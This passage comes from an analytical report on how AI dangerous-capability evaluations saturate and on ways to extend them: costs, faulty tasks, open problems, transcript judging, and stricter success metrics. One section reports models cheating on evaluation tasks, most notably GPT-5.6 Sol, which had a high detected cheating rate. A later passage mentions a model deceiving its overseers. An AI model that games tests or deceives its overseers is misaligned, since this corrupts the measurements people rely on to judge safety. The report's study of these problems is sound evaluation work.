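Developers may withdraw old models before anyone can re-run them on the new tasks. METR tested the first GPT-4 and o1-preview before their developer withdrew them. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it joined the old estimates to the new ones, and the doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days on both versions of the suite. Growth may have been faster than the joined estimates show, though, because both versions of GPT-4 scored lower on the new tasks, and the three earlier models might have too.

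METR points out that the new doubling time for models since 2023 is within the original suite's confidence interval. But that interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the original tasks are in both versions. The difference between the two estimates is therefore more notable than it would be if the suites were unrelated.

Some forecasters link METR's scale to an outside index instead. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on that index, so its horizon should be about 1.7 times as long. Using a similar index from Anthropic, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is close to the working week that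 Faisal reports. This method can give a figure before anyone has written a task that long, but it can't confirm that models complete such tasks, because the relationship comes from models that METR could measure with shorter tasks.

### What a new rung costs and how long it lasts

Paying people to attempt the tasks is one of the largest predictable costs. At the minimum of $50 an hour that Lee reports, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $2,000. If half the attempts succeed and evaluators want completion times from three successful attempts at each task, they need about six attempts, which cost $12,000. A rung of 14 such tasks, the minimum for showing that a model's pass rate is below 20%, would cost $168,000. If a third of the tasks turned out to be faulty after people had attempted them, the evaluators would have to start with 21 tasks and spend $252,000. These figures exclude pay for the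 people who write and check the tasks.

Computing can be much cheaper. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which AI agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined the production records of its third version, covering 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. The logged spending on agents was $105,933, or less than $4 per run. More than a quarter of the runs were checks on the tasks themselves rather than ordinary attempts.

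Checking new tasks also takes people's time. Contributors to Terminal-Bench proposed 1,081 additions or changes, and reviewers rejected or closed 555 of them. The most common reason was that a task was too easy, but many other tasks were ambiguous, gave inconsistent results or had a faulty scoring program.

Testing each new model takes work even after a suite is finished. METR first adjusts its tools on a small practice set. The runs on the main suite should then take about a day, but software often breaks and tasks need repairs. METR then searches the runs for cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before anyone calculates the model's time horizon.

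The top of version 1.1 was useful for a very short time compared with all this work. METR released the suite on 29 January and published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, calls the suite "nearly saturated". METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May but did not publish longer tasks until November.

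Evaluators can estimate how high a new rung has to be. If the best model now has a horizon of *h*, the rung takes *B* days to build, it must then last *U* days, and horizons double every *d* days, its tasks should take people at least

*H* = *h* × 2^((*B*+*U*)/*d*)

In January 2026, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If a new rung takes 300 days to build and the horizon doubles every 89 days, the rung would need 55-hour tasks just to match the best model on the day it was finished. Faisal's figure for November, a working week, is somewhat shorter, so the estimate is a little high but not unreasonable. For the rung to last another 180 days, its tasks would have to take about 224 hours, or more than five working weeks.

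One human attempt at such a task would cost at least $11,200 and take a programmer over a month. That month adds to the time needed to build the task, so the task has to be even longer. The cost of each attempt also doubles whenever the horizon does. Evaluators can't keep timing people on such tasks for long, and will probably have to estimate more of the human times, as METR did for 26 of its 31 longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* also doubts that METR's evaluation team can keep pace.

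Evaluators could shorten the building time by preparing tasks in advance. METR used a reserve of such tasks for its first revision, but few of them were long enough for the models that came next.

### Tasks that only look hard

A suite can seem to have headroom because some of its tasks are impossible. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found 125 Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent had passed honestly, and checked each one in a fixed order:

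1. If the author's own solution fails, the task is broken. This accounted for 14 tasks.
2. If at least half the failures came from faults in the computing environment, the result says little about the agents. This accounted for 8.
3. If saved evidence shows that an agent could pass by fooling the scoring program, the task needs a redesign. This accounted for 4.
4. If the author's solution has been run and passed every time, the task counts as unsolved. This accounted for 78.
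5. For the remaining 21, the records don't establish that a correct solution would pass.

Of the 125 tasks, 47 (38%) gave no sound evidence of a limit on what agents can do. Agents scored zero on one of them, pipeline-tied-weights, because all 18 attempts ended in a fault before the agent could do any real work. Agents also scored zero on iron-codex, but that score is evidence of what they can do, because the task author's solution worked and agents typically wrote about 275,000 tokens before failing.

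Some of the 78 tasks that passed the checks may still not be hard. For 53 of them, the records contain only one run of the author's solution, so requiring two would leave 25 tasks. Some agents may also have failed because of an obstacle the author didn't intend. A few labels could also be wrong. The majority verdict of an automated panel matched human judgement on 41 of 53 disputed runs.

Faulty tasks weaken a rule-out argument, and the problem gets worse as models solve more of the suite, because impossible tasks make up a growing share of those left unsolved. If 5 tasks in a suite of 100 are impossible, they are a tenth of the unsolved tasks when models have solved 50, and half when models have solved 90. The one task that Model C failed in the invented ladder might have been broken.

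Other suites have had faults on a similar scale. METR removed or redefined 55 of its original 170 tasks, about a third. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the roughly 50 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. These proportions aren't fully comparable, because METR sometimes changed a task because it was too easy to cheat on. That kind of fault makes a suite look closer to its ceiling than it is, rather than further from it.

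The safest approach is to check a task for faults before drawing conclusions from a model's failure on it. Evaluators can run the reference solution several times, confirm that an empty answer fails, and ask someone who hasn't seen the solution to attempt the task. Human attempts are expensive, but a successful one shows that the task is possible and how long it takes a person.

### Asking models to write the tasks

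If models could write good tasks, evaluators could build new rungs much faster. In its November 2026 study, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. News accounts of the outcome differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgement.

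The first two statements can both be true if a design can score near the pass mark and still be of no practical use to METR. Faisal's version is harder to reconcile with a score even slightly above the pass mark. On any of these readings, METR could not yet have handed the work to a model, although the newest models had improved considerably in a year.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that this kind of work is difficult for models. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. Building an environment, the software in which a task runs, is only part of writing a task. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which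 jobs they gave to agents as the models improved, so the rates may not depend on the models' ability alone.

Models can already produce many tasks if a program can check the answers, and developers use them this way to generate practice puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. Tasks for a top rung are more difficult to produce, since the best models must fail them because the tasks are hard, not because they are broken. A model that can't solve a task may not notice that the reference solution is wrong, and testing the task on other models won't help, because they would fail a broken task too. A person would still have to establish that the task is possible, which is the slow and expensive part of making long tasks.

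## Building tasks harder than experts can do

When a person completes a task, evaluators learn that it is possible and how long it takes, and they have someone who can judge other answers. If a task is too hard for experts, evaluators can't use a human solution to show that it is possible or measure its difficulty by how long a person takes, and there may be no one able to grade it. Evaluators have tried several ways to work around these problems.

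### Open problems that a computer can check

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a test Epoch AI built from 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. All were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

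A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI accepts either a proof or a disproof, so a model can still complete the task if the conjecture is false. Another design, FrontierMath: Open Problems, requires a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, which a program tests. Its makers estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, so failure on those problems gives no information about a model's ability. The Lean format mostly avoids this problem, although a conjecture could be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms.

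Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly exhausted FrontierMath's hardest tier, resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, which brought its total to five:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
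| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the last three conjectures cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the benchmark's rules. Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five on each, and all failed. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

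By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's web page. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The count includes solutions from any solver, on any budget, after any number of attempts, so it isn't a benchmark score. But it shows that Astra's 3% was a poor indicator of what AI systems could achieve with more resources or a newer model.

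Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Until then, evaluators can judge only by past failed attempts, and there may have been few of them. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He tried to leave such problems out, but accepts that some of the 68 may have surprisingly simple solutions. Seven of them concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and a single insight could conceivably settle all seven.

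A score can also understate a model's mathematical ability. A model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if it needs standard results that Lean's library doesn't yet include. A score can overstate ability too, because Lean can't check that the formal statement matches the original question. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that Epoch AI had translated with software. SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise says that, for ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement is the right one and judge whether the result matters.

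### Why failing an open problem says little about safety

In the rule-out argument, a model's failure on a task is evidence that it can't carry out a dangerous activity only if the activity requires at least as much ability as the task. Solving an open problem in mathematics almost certainly requires more ability than the dangerous activity. GPT-5.5 resolved none of the 68 conjectures, but months earlier it had completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

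Mathematics and hacking are different skills, but the same problem arises within a single field. Many attacks need no original research. In Irregular's example of an operation modelled on a real hacking group, a newcomer could in principle manage every step. A model could fail every task that requires finding a new class of security flaw and still be able to carry out that operation. A suite of open problems may therefore have plenty of headroom without supporting a claim that a model is safe.

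Open problems seem more relevant to thresholds about research, such as the ability to replace expert researchers. Even there, a model's failure to settle an open conjecture proves little, because nearly all professional mathematicians would fail too.

### Problems built from a known answer

Evaluators can make sure that a problem has a solution by starting from the answer. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product can take far longer. Grading doesn't require an expert, since anyone can multiply the two numbers again. But the task tests only one narrow skill. And if the primes are large enough, no known method will find them in a lifetime.

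Evaluators use the same idea in hacking tests when they plant weaknesses for a model to find, as AISI did in The Last Ones. Because they know the route, they can score each step automatically. But they can't plant a kind of weakness that nobody has thought of, so this method is better for making a search long than for making it require original ideas.

The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom compare with their own, uses problems that mathematicians had already solved in their research but never published. Because experts have solved them, the problems are known to be solvable but aren't beyond experts. In the project's second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing grade.

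Grading took a lot of work even with the answers available, because a correct proof may look nothing like the contributor's. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, for a total of 78 to 117 reviews. The organisers would have to repeat this work for every new system. But the referees could judge novelty and give a flawed proof partial credit, neither of which Lean can do.

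### Scores that can pass the best human

Evaluators can also ask a model for the best result it can get and set no maximum score. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. A skilled person makes the code 4 times as fast in 4 to 8 hours, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Evaluators don't need to know how to achieve that speedup themselves, because they can measure the running time and check that the code still works.

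METR's RE-Bench, an earlier set of research problems, uses this kind of scoring. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1, so a model that improves on the reference scores above 1.

Very high scores are much harder to interpret. Speed-ups multiply, so it makes more sense to compare them by counting doublings. The human speed-up of 4 is two doublings, and Mythos Preview's speed-up of 52 is about 5.7. A speed-up 13 times as large therefore doesn't make the model 13 times as capable. If a person needed 2 to 4 hours for every doubling, reaching 52 would take 11 to 23 hours. The real figure is probably higher, because people usually find the easy savings first, and some might never reach 52.

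The score also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. It has a maximum, because hardware can run a program only so fast, but evaluators may not know what that maximum is. If two models both stop at 60, they may have reached the limit of their ability or the limit of the hardware.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that expresses such results in human time. METR gave people eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This method lets evaluators compare two models without knowing the best possible solution, but it measures what a person and a model achieve together, so it can't show how far the model would get by itself.

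Public competitions can supply a human record to beat. In its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. However, models may learn from the published entries.

### Projects rated by estimate

Some work is beyond any one person mainly because there is so much of it. Evaluators can ask specialists to estimate how long such work would take, as METR already does for most of its longest software tasks.

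Anthropic did this for biology research with Claude Mythos 5.2, according to system card passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

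These figures are opinions rather than measurements. If they are as rough as METR's estimates for software tasks, which are usually within a factor of four of the true time, the true time for the 15-day estimate could be anywhere from about 4 to 60 days. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is more reliable if the graders made similar errors both times, since those errors would largely cancel out.

It is also unclear what the 15 days would produce. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so 15 days may be how long people would need to write a plan that doesn't work. Anthropic found the model was good at literature review and computational analysis, but overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Thezvi thinks one more modest improvement is unlikely to have made the model dangerous, but doubts this method would give warning of a sudden change. He also wants Anthropic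 to explain what result would have crossed its next threshold, which seems a fair request for any test that relies on estimates.

### Judgement that only specialists can grade

Automatic scoring limits the tasks evaluators can set. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's warning that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgements. Naam argues that tests of this kind favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He estimates that Google's models, used inside the company, complete tasks of about nine minutes 80% of the time. By his calculation, extrapolating METR's results would give a task length 41 times as long. Part of that gap arises because METR uses contractors who are new to each project.

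Training may widen the difference. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which is one reason models have improved so much at code and mathematics. A suite made only of tasks that a program can check could rate a model far above expert level even if it is still poor at choosing what to work on.

METR's November 2026 suite includes tasks that test judgement. Models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade. They also had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance. METR had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 in September.

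The two tasks have different limits. Researchers grading a design can recognise one that is better than their own, at least up to a point. But if evaluators score a model by how closely its ratings match those of human experts, the best possible result is perfect agreement. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong. Such a test can show that a model is below expert level but can't measure how far a model exceeds that level.

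Progress is also hard to track. METR rates evaluation designs as above or below a bar, and no one could calculate a doubling time from those two labels. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

### Runs in which the model cheated

A model sometimes gets a high score by breaking the rules or exploiting a fault in the test. The evaluators then have to decide how to count that attempt. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, passes two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats in six. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluators count the six as failures, 50% if they leave them out, and 80% if they count them as successes.

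METR (2026) met this problem on a large scale with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon under each rule:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
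| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval in the second row is so wide because leaving out those runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The standard rule's estimate is well below the 40-hour threshold from the earlier examples, while the estimates from both alternatives are well above it.

None of the three rules is clearly right. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a success is too generous. But the standard rule is likely to give too low an estimate, which is the unsafe kind of error for a developer trying to rule out a danger.

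METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models. It also believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so repeating the runs with clearer instructions might recover some of the lost data.

Cheating is harder to recognise above expert level, because an extraordinary score could be real and there is no human result to compare it with. Lean proofs are unusually well protected against cheating. Epoch AI rechecks each proof from scratch in a separate environment and accepts it only if it proves exactly the original statement from the standard axioms. Optimisation tasks have no equally strict check, so someone usually has to read the winning code.

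### Is expert judgement the scarce input?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the supply of highly qualified people limits how well anyone can measure advanced AI. In their model, a benchmark's validity *B* is the sum of what its tasks contribute, and random noise in the scores is proportional to 1/*B*. With *b* for a task's difficulty and *c* for the capability of the best models,

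contribution of a task = *w* × φ(*b* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *w* is the task's weight, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how much developers or models know about the task in advance. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability and falls as the gap between them grows, because a task that every model passes or every model fails doesn't show which models are more capable.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, weights of 1 and no advance exposure, and let φ(*x*) be e^(−*x*²) as an illustration. *B* is about 1.39 when *c* is 3 but falls to 0.018 when *c* reaches 5, and the noise becomes about 75 times as large. To restore the benchmark, its makers need tasks with a difficulty near 5. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a task rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, because fewer people can write harder tasks. They also argue that private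 producers will spend too little, since most of the benefit of a good benchmark goes to others.

The rising cost is an assumption, not a result, so the argument depends on whether hard tasks need scarce experts. The paper supports the assumption with data on more than a thousand professionals from the labour platform micro1, where evaluation work requiring a lot of judgement pays more. The data show that such people are expensive to hire, but not that every hard task needs them.

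Open-ended optimisation tasks are the clearest counterexample to the model that gives each task a fixed difficulty. Anthropic's speed-up task could distinguish between AI models when they made the code 4 times faster, and it still could at 50 times. Anthropic needed people to write the original code and set a human reference point, but after that, grading consisted almost entirely of timing the code. The task doesn't need to be replaced until AI models approach the limit of the hardware.

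Tests built from open problems still depend on human experts. Lean grades the answers, but Erdős and others posed the questions over decades, and the evidence that they were hard came from generations of mathematicians. Bloom then judged which 68 of 652 problems to keep. Models are now solving these problems, and replacing them would take more of the same judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that experts have only begun to understand the new proofs, and that finding the right question is often harder than answering it.

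A known answer saves expert time only when a program can compare it with the model's answer, as with factoring large numbers. First Proof needed thirty referees because a program couldn't make that comparison.

Expert judgement is probably scarce for many of the tasks that dangerous-capability testing needs, though not for every kind of hard task. Plans for dangerous laboratory work, for example, still need specialists to grade them. If a model's plan went beyond what those specialists know, they might not be able to tell a breakthrough from a mistake.

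## What a saturated suite can still reveal

Harder tasks are slow and expensive to build, so evaluators have good reason to learn more from the tasks they already have. Two models can pass every task in a suite and still work very differently. One may solve a task directly, while the other solves it after several failed fixes.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences on CORE-Bench, where AI agents must reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others missed one task, scoring 97.4%. These included GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run.

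They also searched the agents' transcripts, the full records of what each agent wrote and did. In the original 45 tasks, they found 15 errors and 20 tasks with a shortcut, such as a file that already contained the answer. Weaker agents hadn't got far enough to run into these problems. Testers of dangerous capabilities should probably make the same check first, because a model that passes by a shortcut hasn't demonstrated the ability. The suite may therefore have more headroom than the score suggests. On CORE-Bench, though, scores stayed near the maximum after the corrections.

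### Predicting ability from correct answers

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether correct transcripts can also show how capable a model is. The researchers simulated saturation with past models, whose ability on harder tasks they could measure. They grouped the models by six-month release period, then used seven or eight reference models from one period to make predictions about eight target models from the next.

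A task counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The researchers sampled up to 100 of these tasks in each of four fields (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity) and kept only transcripts that ended in a correct answer. To measure the abilities they wanted to predict, they fitted an item response theory model to the AI models' passes and failures on the remaining, harder tasks. They kept each task's difficulty fixed from one period to the next, so that all the abilities in a field were on one scale.

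They tried four prediction methods. For comparison, a baseline gave every target model the average ability of the reference models, since a perfect score is no basis for choosing another figure. The errors below are averages over 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Method | How it works | Mean squared error | Cost per six-month period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Assume the reference models' average | 1.37 | – |
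| Text features | Count things such as length, tool calls and expressions of doubt | 0.86 | Free |
| Embeddings | Convert each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content | 1.01 | A few cents |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge rates one transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 | $2–7 |
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge picks which of two transcripts came from the more capable model | 0.26 | $55–105 |

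In pairwise judging, the judge sees two correct solutions to the same task, in both orders. Suppose it prefers the new model to a reference model in *w* of *n* comparisons, and the reference model's ability is θᵣ. The new model's estimated ability is then

θᵣ + ln((*w* + 1) / (*n* − *w* + 1)) / *k*

where *k* is the judge's sensitivity, which the researchers measure by having it compare reference models of known ability. If θᵣ is 0.5, *k* is 0.8 and the judge prefers the new model 70 times out of 100, the logarithm is 0.83 and the estimate is about 1.5. The researchers then combine the estimates from all the reference models and benchmarks.

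Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of about 5.3, and the remaining squared error had a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.34. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The eight models from early 2026 spanned only about one unit in cybersecurity, so an error of half a unit could still put them in the wrong order. Across the four fields together, none of the other three methods significantly beat the baseline on the paper's main test, which also penalises confident errors. When each field was tested separately, pairwise judging passed only in coding and cybersecurity.

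The baseline is easy to beat because it doesn't account for progress. In coding, the models from early 2026 had an average ability of about 1.3, compared with 0.3 for their reference models, so extending the recent trend would probably have reduced the error too.

The simulation was also easier for pairwise judging than a truly exhausted suite would be, because some weaker models still failed tasks that counted as saturated. When the researchers kept only the tasks that every reference and target model had solved, the method's error rose from about a fifth of the baseline's to about half. It still worked well in coding, with 19% of the baseline's error, and fairly well in cybersecurity, with 40%. In science it was no better than the baseline.

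### What the judges use

In coding and mathematics, removing any one third of every transcript, whether the first, middle or last, did not significantly increase the judges' error. In cybersecurity, the last third mattered most, and it was the only third that let the judges beat the baseline on its own.

The type of content mattered more. Hiding the models' reasoning increased the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Hiding their tool use (the commands they ran and the results) increased the error about fourfold in cybersecurity but had no effect in coding. Hiding their ordinary messages made no significant difference in any field.

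This is mainly a problem for outside evaluators of closed models, because developers can read their own models' full reasoning but usually hide it from outsiders. The main experiments used models that anyone can download. In a separate coding test with all reasoning hidden, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for each of six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but six models in one field are not much evidence.

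The judges can also reward the wrong things. In one physics example, the judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer to gpt-oss-20b's because it included a derivation, but missed a mistake in the derivation. GLM-5.2 was the more capable model, so the verdict was right, but the same preference might make a strong model trained to answer briefly look weaker than it is. In at least two cases, the predictions got worse as the judges saw more tasks, which suggests a systematic bias.

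### The jump that the judges missed

The most serious failure for early warning came with the first reasoning models, in early 2025. In mathematics, judging calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. For comparison, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released two years later, are about 2.6 units apart. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text only roughly halved the error, so the text's unfamiliar style can't explain all of it.

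A large increase in ability isn't enough to cause this failure, since pairwise judging in the main tests was about as accurate for models far above the strongest reference model as for those close to it. The more likely cause is that the new training method changed how a solution's appearance relates to the model's capability. Evaluators could discover such a change only by testing the model on harder tasks, which a saturated suite doesn't have. The researchers didn't have enough older results to repeat this check in coding and cybersecurity, so nobody knows how pairwise judging would handle a similar jump in the fields where it works best.

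Even an accurate prediction only places a model relative to others. To rule out a danger, a developer would also need to know where the capability threshold lies on that scale. The method also requires reference models of known ability, and once those models pass every task, their abilities will have to be estimated too. Older reference models are a poor substitute. In science, the squared error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025 but 10.39 with those from 2023. Transcripts therefore seem more useful for flagging a model that needs further testing than for clearing one.

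### Requiring success every time

A simpler way to regain headroom is to keep the same tasks but run each one several times, counting it as passed only if every run succeeds. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) traces this measure to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks but passed only 25% of the tasks all eight times it tried them. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them all eight times, so some tasks were much easier for it than others.

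More recent models show a similar gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks:

| Model | Passed at least once | Passed all 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the stricter measure, at 47.5%. Even with only three runs, scores on the coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026) were two to three times lower when models had to pass every run instead of at least one.

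The stricter score measures reliability, which may not be what the threshold requires. Raising the pass mark makes the test harder, so evaluators have to show again that the dangerous activity requires at least as much ability as the harder test. For example, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It would fail if the rule required 10 of 10, but it could still attack a small, weakly defended network.

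An attacker who can retry needs only one success. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but will succeed on all five only 3% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those a model solves consistently, inconsistently and never. An attacker who keeps retrying can eventually complete tasks in the first two groups, so only the third counts as headroom.

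Developers may also be able to turn occasional successes into regular ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a gap between a model's success rate on one attempt and over many can be a reason to use reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more common. It also warns that the success rate over many attempts isn't an upper limit on what the model could do after such training.

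The stricter rule suits a threshold where one mistake would end the operation, as it might for a model hiding from a security team or deceiving its overseers for months. But the rule doesn't always restore headroom. For example, the two models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range succeeded in every completed run.

### An 80% time horizon

METR also reports the length of task at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. It uses the same runs and the same fitted curve as for the 50% horizon. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have these horizons at stricter success rates:

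| Required success rate | Length of task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that METR's suite still has plenty of headroom if evaluators require 80% or 95% success. He is right that this makes recent models measurable again. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, well within the suite's range, whereas METR could only place the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

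The choice of success threshold can change how large an advance looks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original suite, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. The lower figure is uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but doesn't rule out an increase of anywhere from 0% to 50%.

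Models consistently pass or consistently fail most of METR's tasks, so raising the success threshold to 80% mostly tests whether a model can do a wider range of tasks. An 80% horizon therefore doesn't measure reliability the way repeated runs of one task do.

Breadth matters for a threshold such as replacing a human researcher, who has to handle whatever the job requires. It matters less for a threshold about misuse, because an attacker can choose the tasks that the model does well. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% gives a smaller number but doesn't make the model any less dangerous in an attacker's hands.

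### Tighter budgets and fewer tools

Evaluators can also lower scores by giving models fewer tokens, less time or fewer tools. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but a limit of $200 per run would have separated them. It would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs, which had a median cost of $429, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, which had a median cost of $168, would still have succeeded. This assumes that neither model would have changed its approach to save money.

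A test with this limit measures efficiency. The limit would usually violate the elicitation premise, because real attackers don't have to accept the evaluators' budget. But it is fair if the threshold concerns people with few resources. For example, a $200 limit is right for a developer worried about attackers who can spend only $200. The developer would have to repeat the test often, though, because the median cost fell by about 60% between the two Astra models.

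Testing a model without tools shows what it can do on its own. That result is relevant to a capability threshold only if attackers would also lack those tools, but almost anyone can use web search and ordinary hacking software. Blocking web access is still sensible when the solutions to a test are online.

Another option is to make the budget part of the score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people for the same money below that amount, and less above it. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT Speedrun and estimated that people spend about $2,500 there for each 1% increase in speed. Six models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

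The score depends on how much a model improves the code, so it can keep rising after a pass-or-fail test would have saturated. The score is most relevant to thresholds about speeding up AI research, where a developer needs to know whether agents can replace paid human work. The cost of the human work is only a rough estimate, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort involved.

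## What passing the hardest available tasks allows one to conclude

When a model solves every task in a suite, some people conclude only that the suite can no longer rule out the danger. Others conclude that the model has reached the capability threshold, or that it would be dangerous in use. Each of these three conclusions depends on an assumption that the score alone doesn't establish.

| Claim | What must be true besides the perfect score |
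| --- | --- |
| The suite no longer rules out the threshold | The model passed honestly, without a shortcut or a leaked answer |
| The model has reached the threshold | Any model that can do these tasks can also do the dangerous activity |
| The model is dangerous in use | Someone with harmful aims, or the model itself, could use the ability despite safeguards, defenders and practical obstacles |

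### What each claim takes to support

Evaluators can usually establish the claim about the suite by reading the transcripts. That claim does not establish whether other evidence, such as a different suite or an uplift trial, still rules out the danger.

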